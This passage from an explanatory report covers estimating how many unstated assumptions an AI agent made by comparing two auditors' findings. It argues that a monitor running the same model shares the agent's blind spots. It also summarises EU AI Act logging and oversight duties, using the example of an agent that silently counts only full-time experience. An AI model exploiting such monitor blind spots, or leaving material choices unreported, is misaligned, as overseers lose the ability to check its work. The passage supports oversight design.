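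The estimate is too low because both auditors find the same easy defaults, and the large overlap makes it look as if they have found nearly everything. If neither could ever notice the obscure defaults, those would not affect the estimate. Auditors with different specialties can make the estimate too high. For example, if one looks mainly at currencies and the other mainly at dates, their lists hardly overlap.

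AI auditors probably share blind spots. When Canale and Soulis compared the 13 models' diagnoses, pairs of models chose the same step to repair in 62% of cases on average. All 13 models got five of the 62 failures wrong. The agent's own ledger could serve as one of the two lists, but a monitor running the same model would be a poor source for the other. A person who knows the supplier, or a program that checks every field on the form, is more likely to miss different things.

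Auditors should remove false alarms before estimating the total, since an invented default on one list inflates it. They can also check the estimate using similar tasks with planted gaps. If the estimate of 15 is right, one auditor found 80% of the defaults and the other found 67%. If the same two people find only half of the planted gaps, more than one default is probably missing.

### What the EU AI Act requires

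The EU AI Act's rules on logging and human oversight apply only to high-risk systems. According to the National Law Review, these include AI used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. An agent that pays a company's suppliers probably isn't high-risk, but its owner would have to check.

The rules don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect in July 2026, postponed them. For the uses just listed, they will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI in products that already have to meet EU safety rules, such as medical devices and machinery, they will apply from 2 August 2028.

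Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be capable of recording events automatically throughout their lifetime. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping* gives the text, under which the logs must cover events relevant to three purposes:

- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk, or in which somebody has substantially modified it
- helping the provider monitor the system after its release
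- helping the organization that uses the system monitor its operation

In an appendix, Kainan and Hershman summarize other articles that set duties for people. Under Article 14, providers have to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Article 26 requires organizations that use the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

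None of these provisions, as Kainan and Hershman and Janssen describe them, explicitly requires a list of assumptions. Article 12 is about events. Entering "CAD" in a form is clearly an event, but the fact that nobody specified the currency may not be. A provider could argue that a material default belongs in the log if it creates a risk, but the text doesn't settle the point.

Janssen considers Article 14 the stronger basis for requiring more than a bare log, because a record that can't be used to answer a question about some aspect of the system is no evidence that anyone could have overseen that aspect. Suppose an employer uses an agent to screen job applications and asks for "two years' experience". The agent counts only full-time work and rejects everyone who worked part-time. A log of each rejection might satisfy Article 12, but the person responsible for oversight couldn't tell from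 it that the agent had chosen to count only full-time work.
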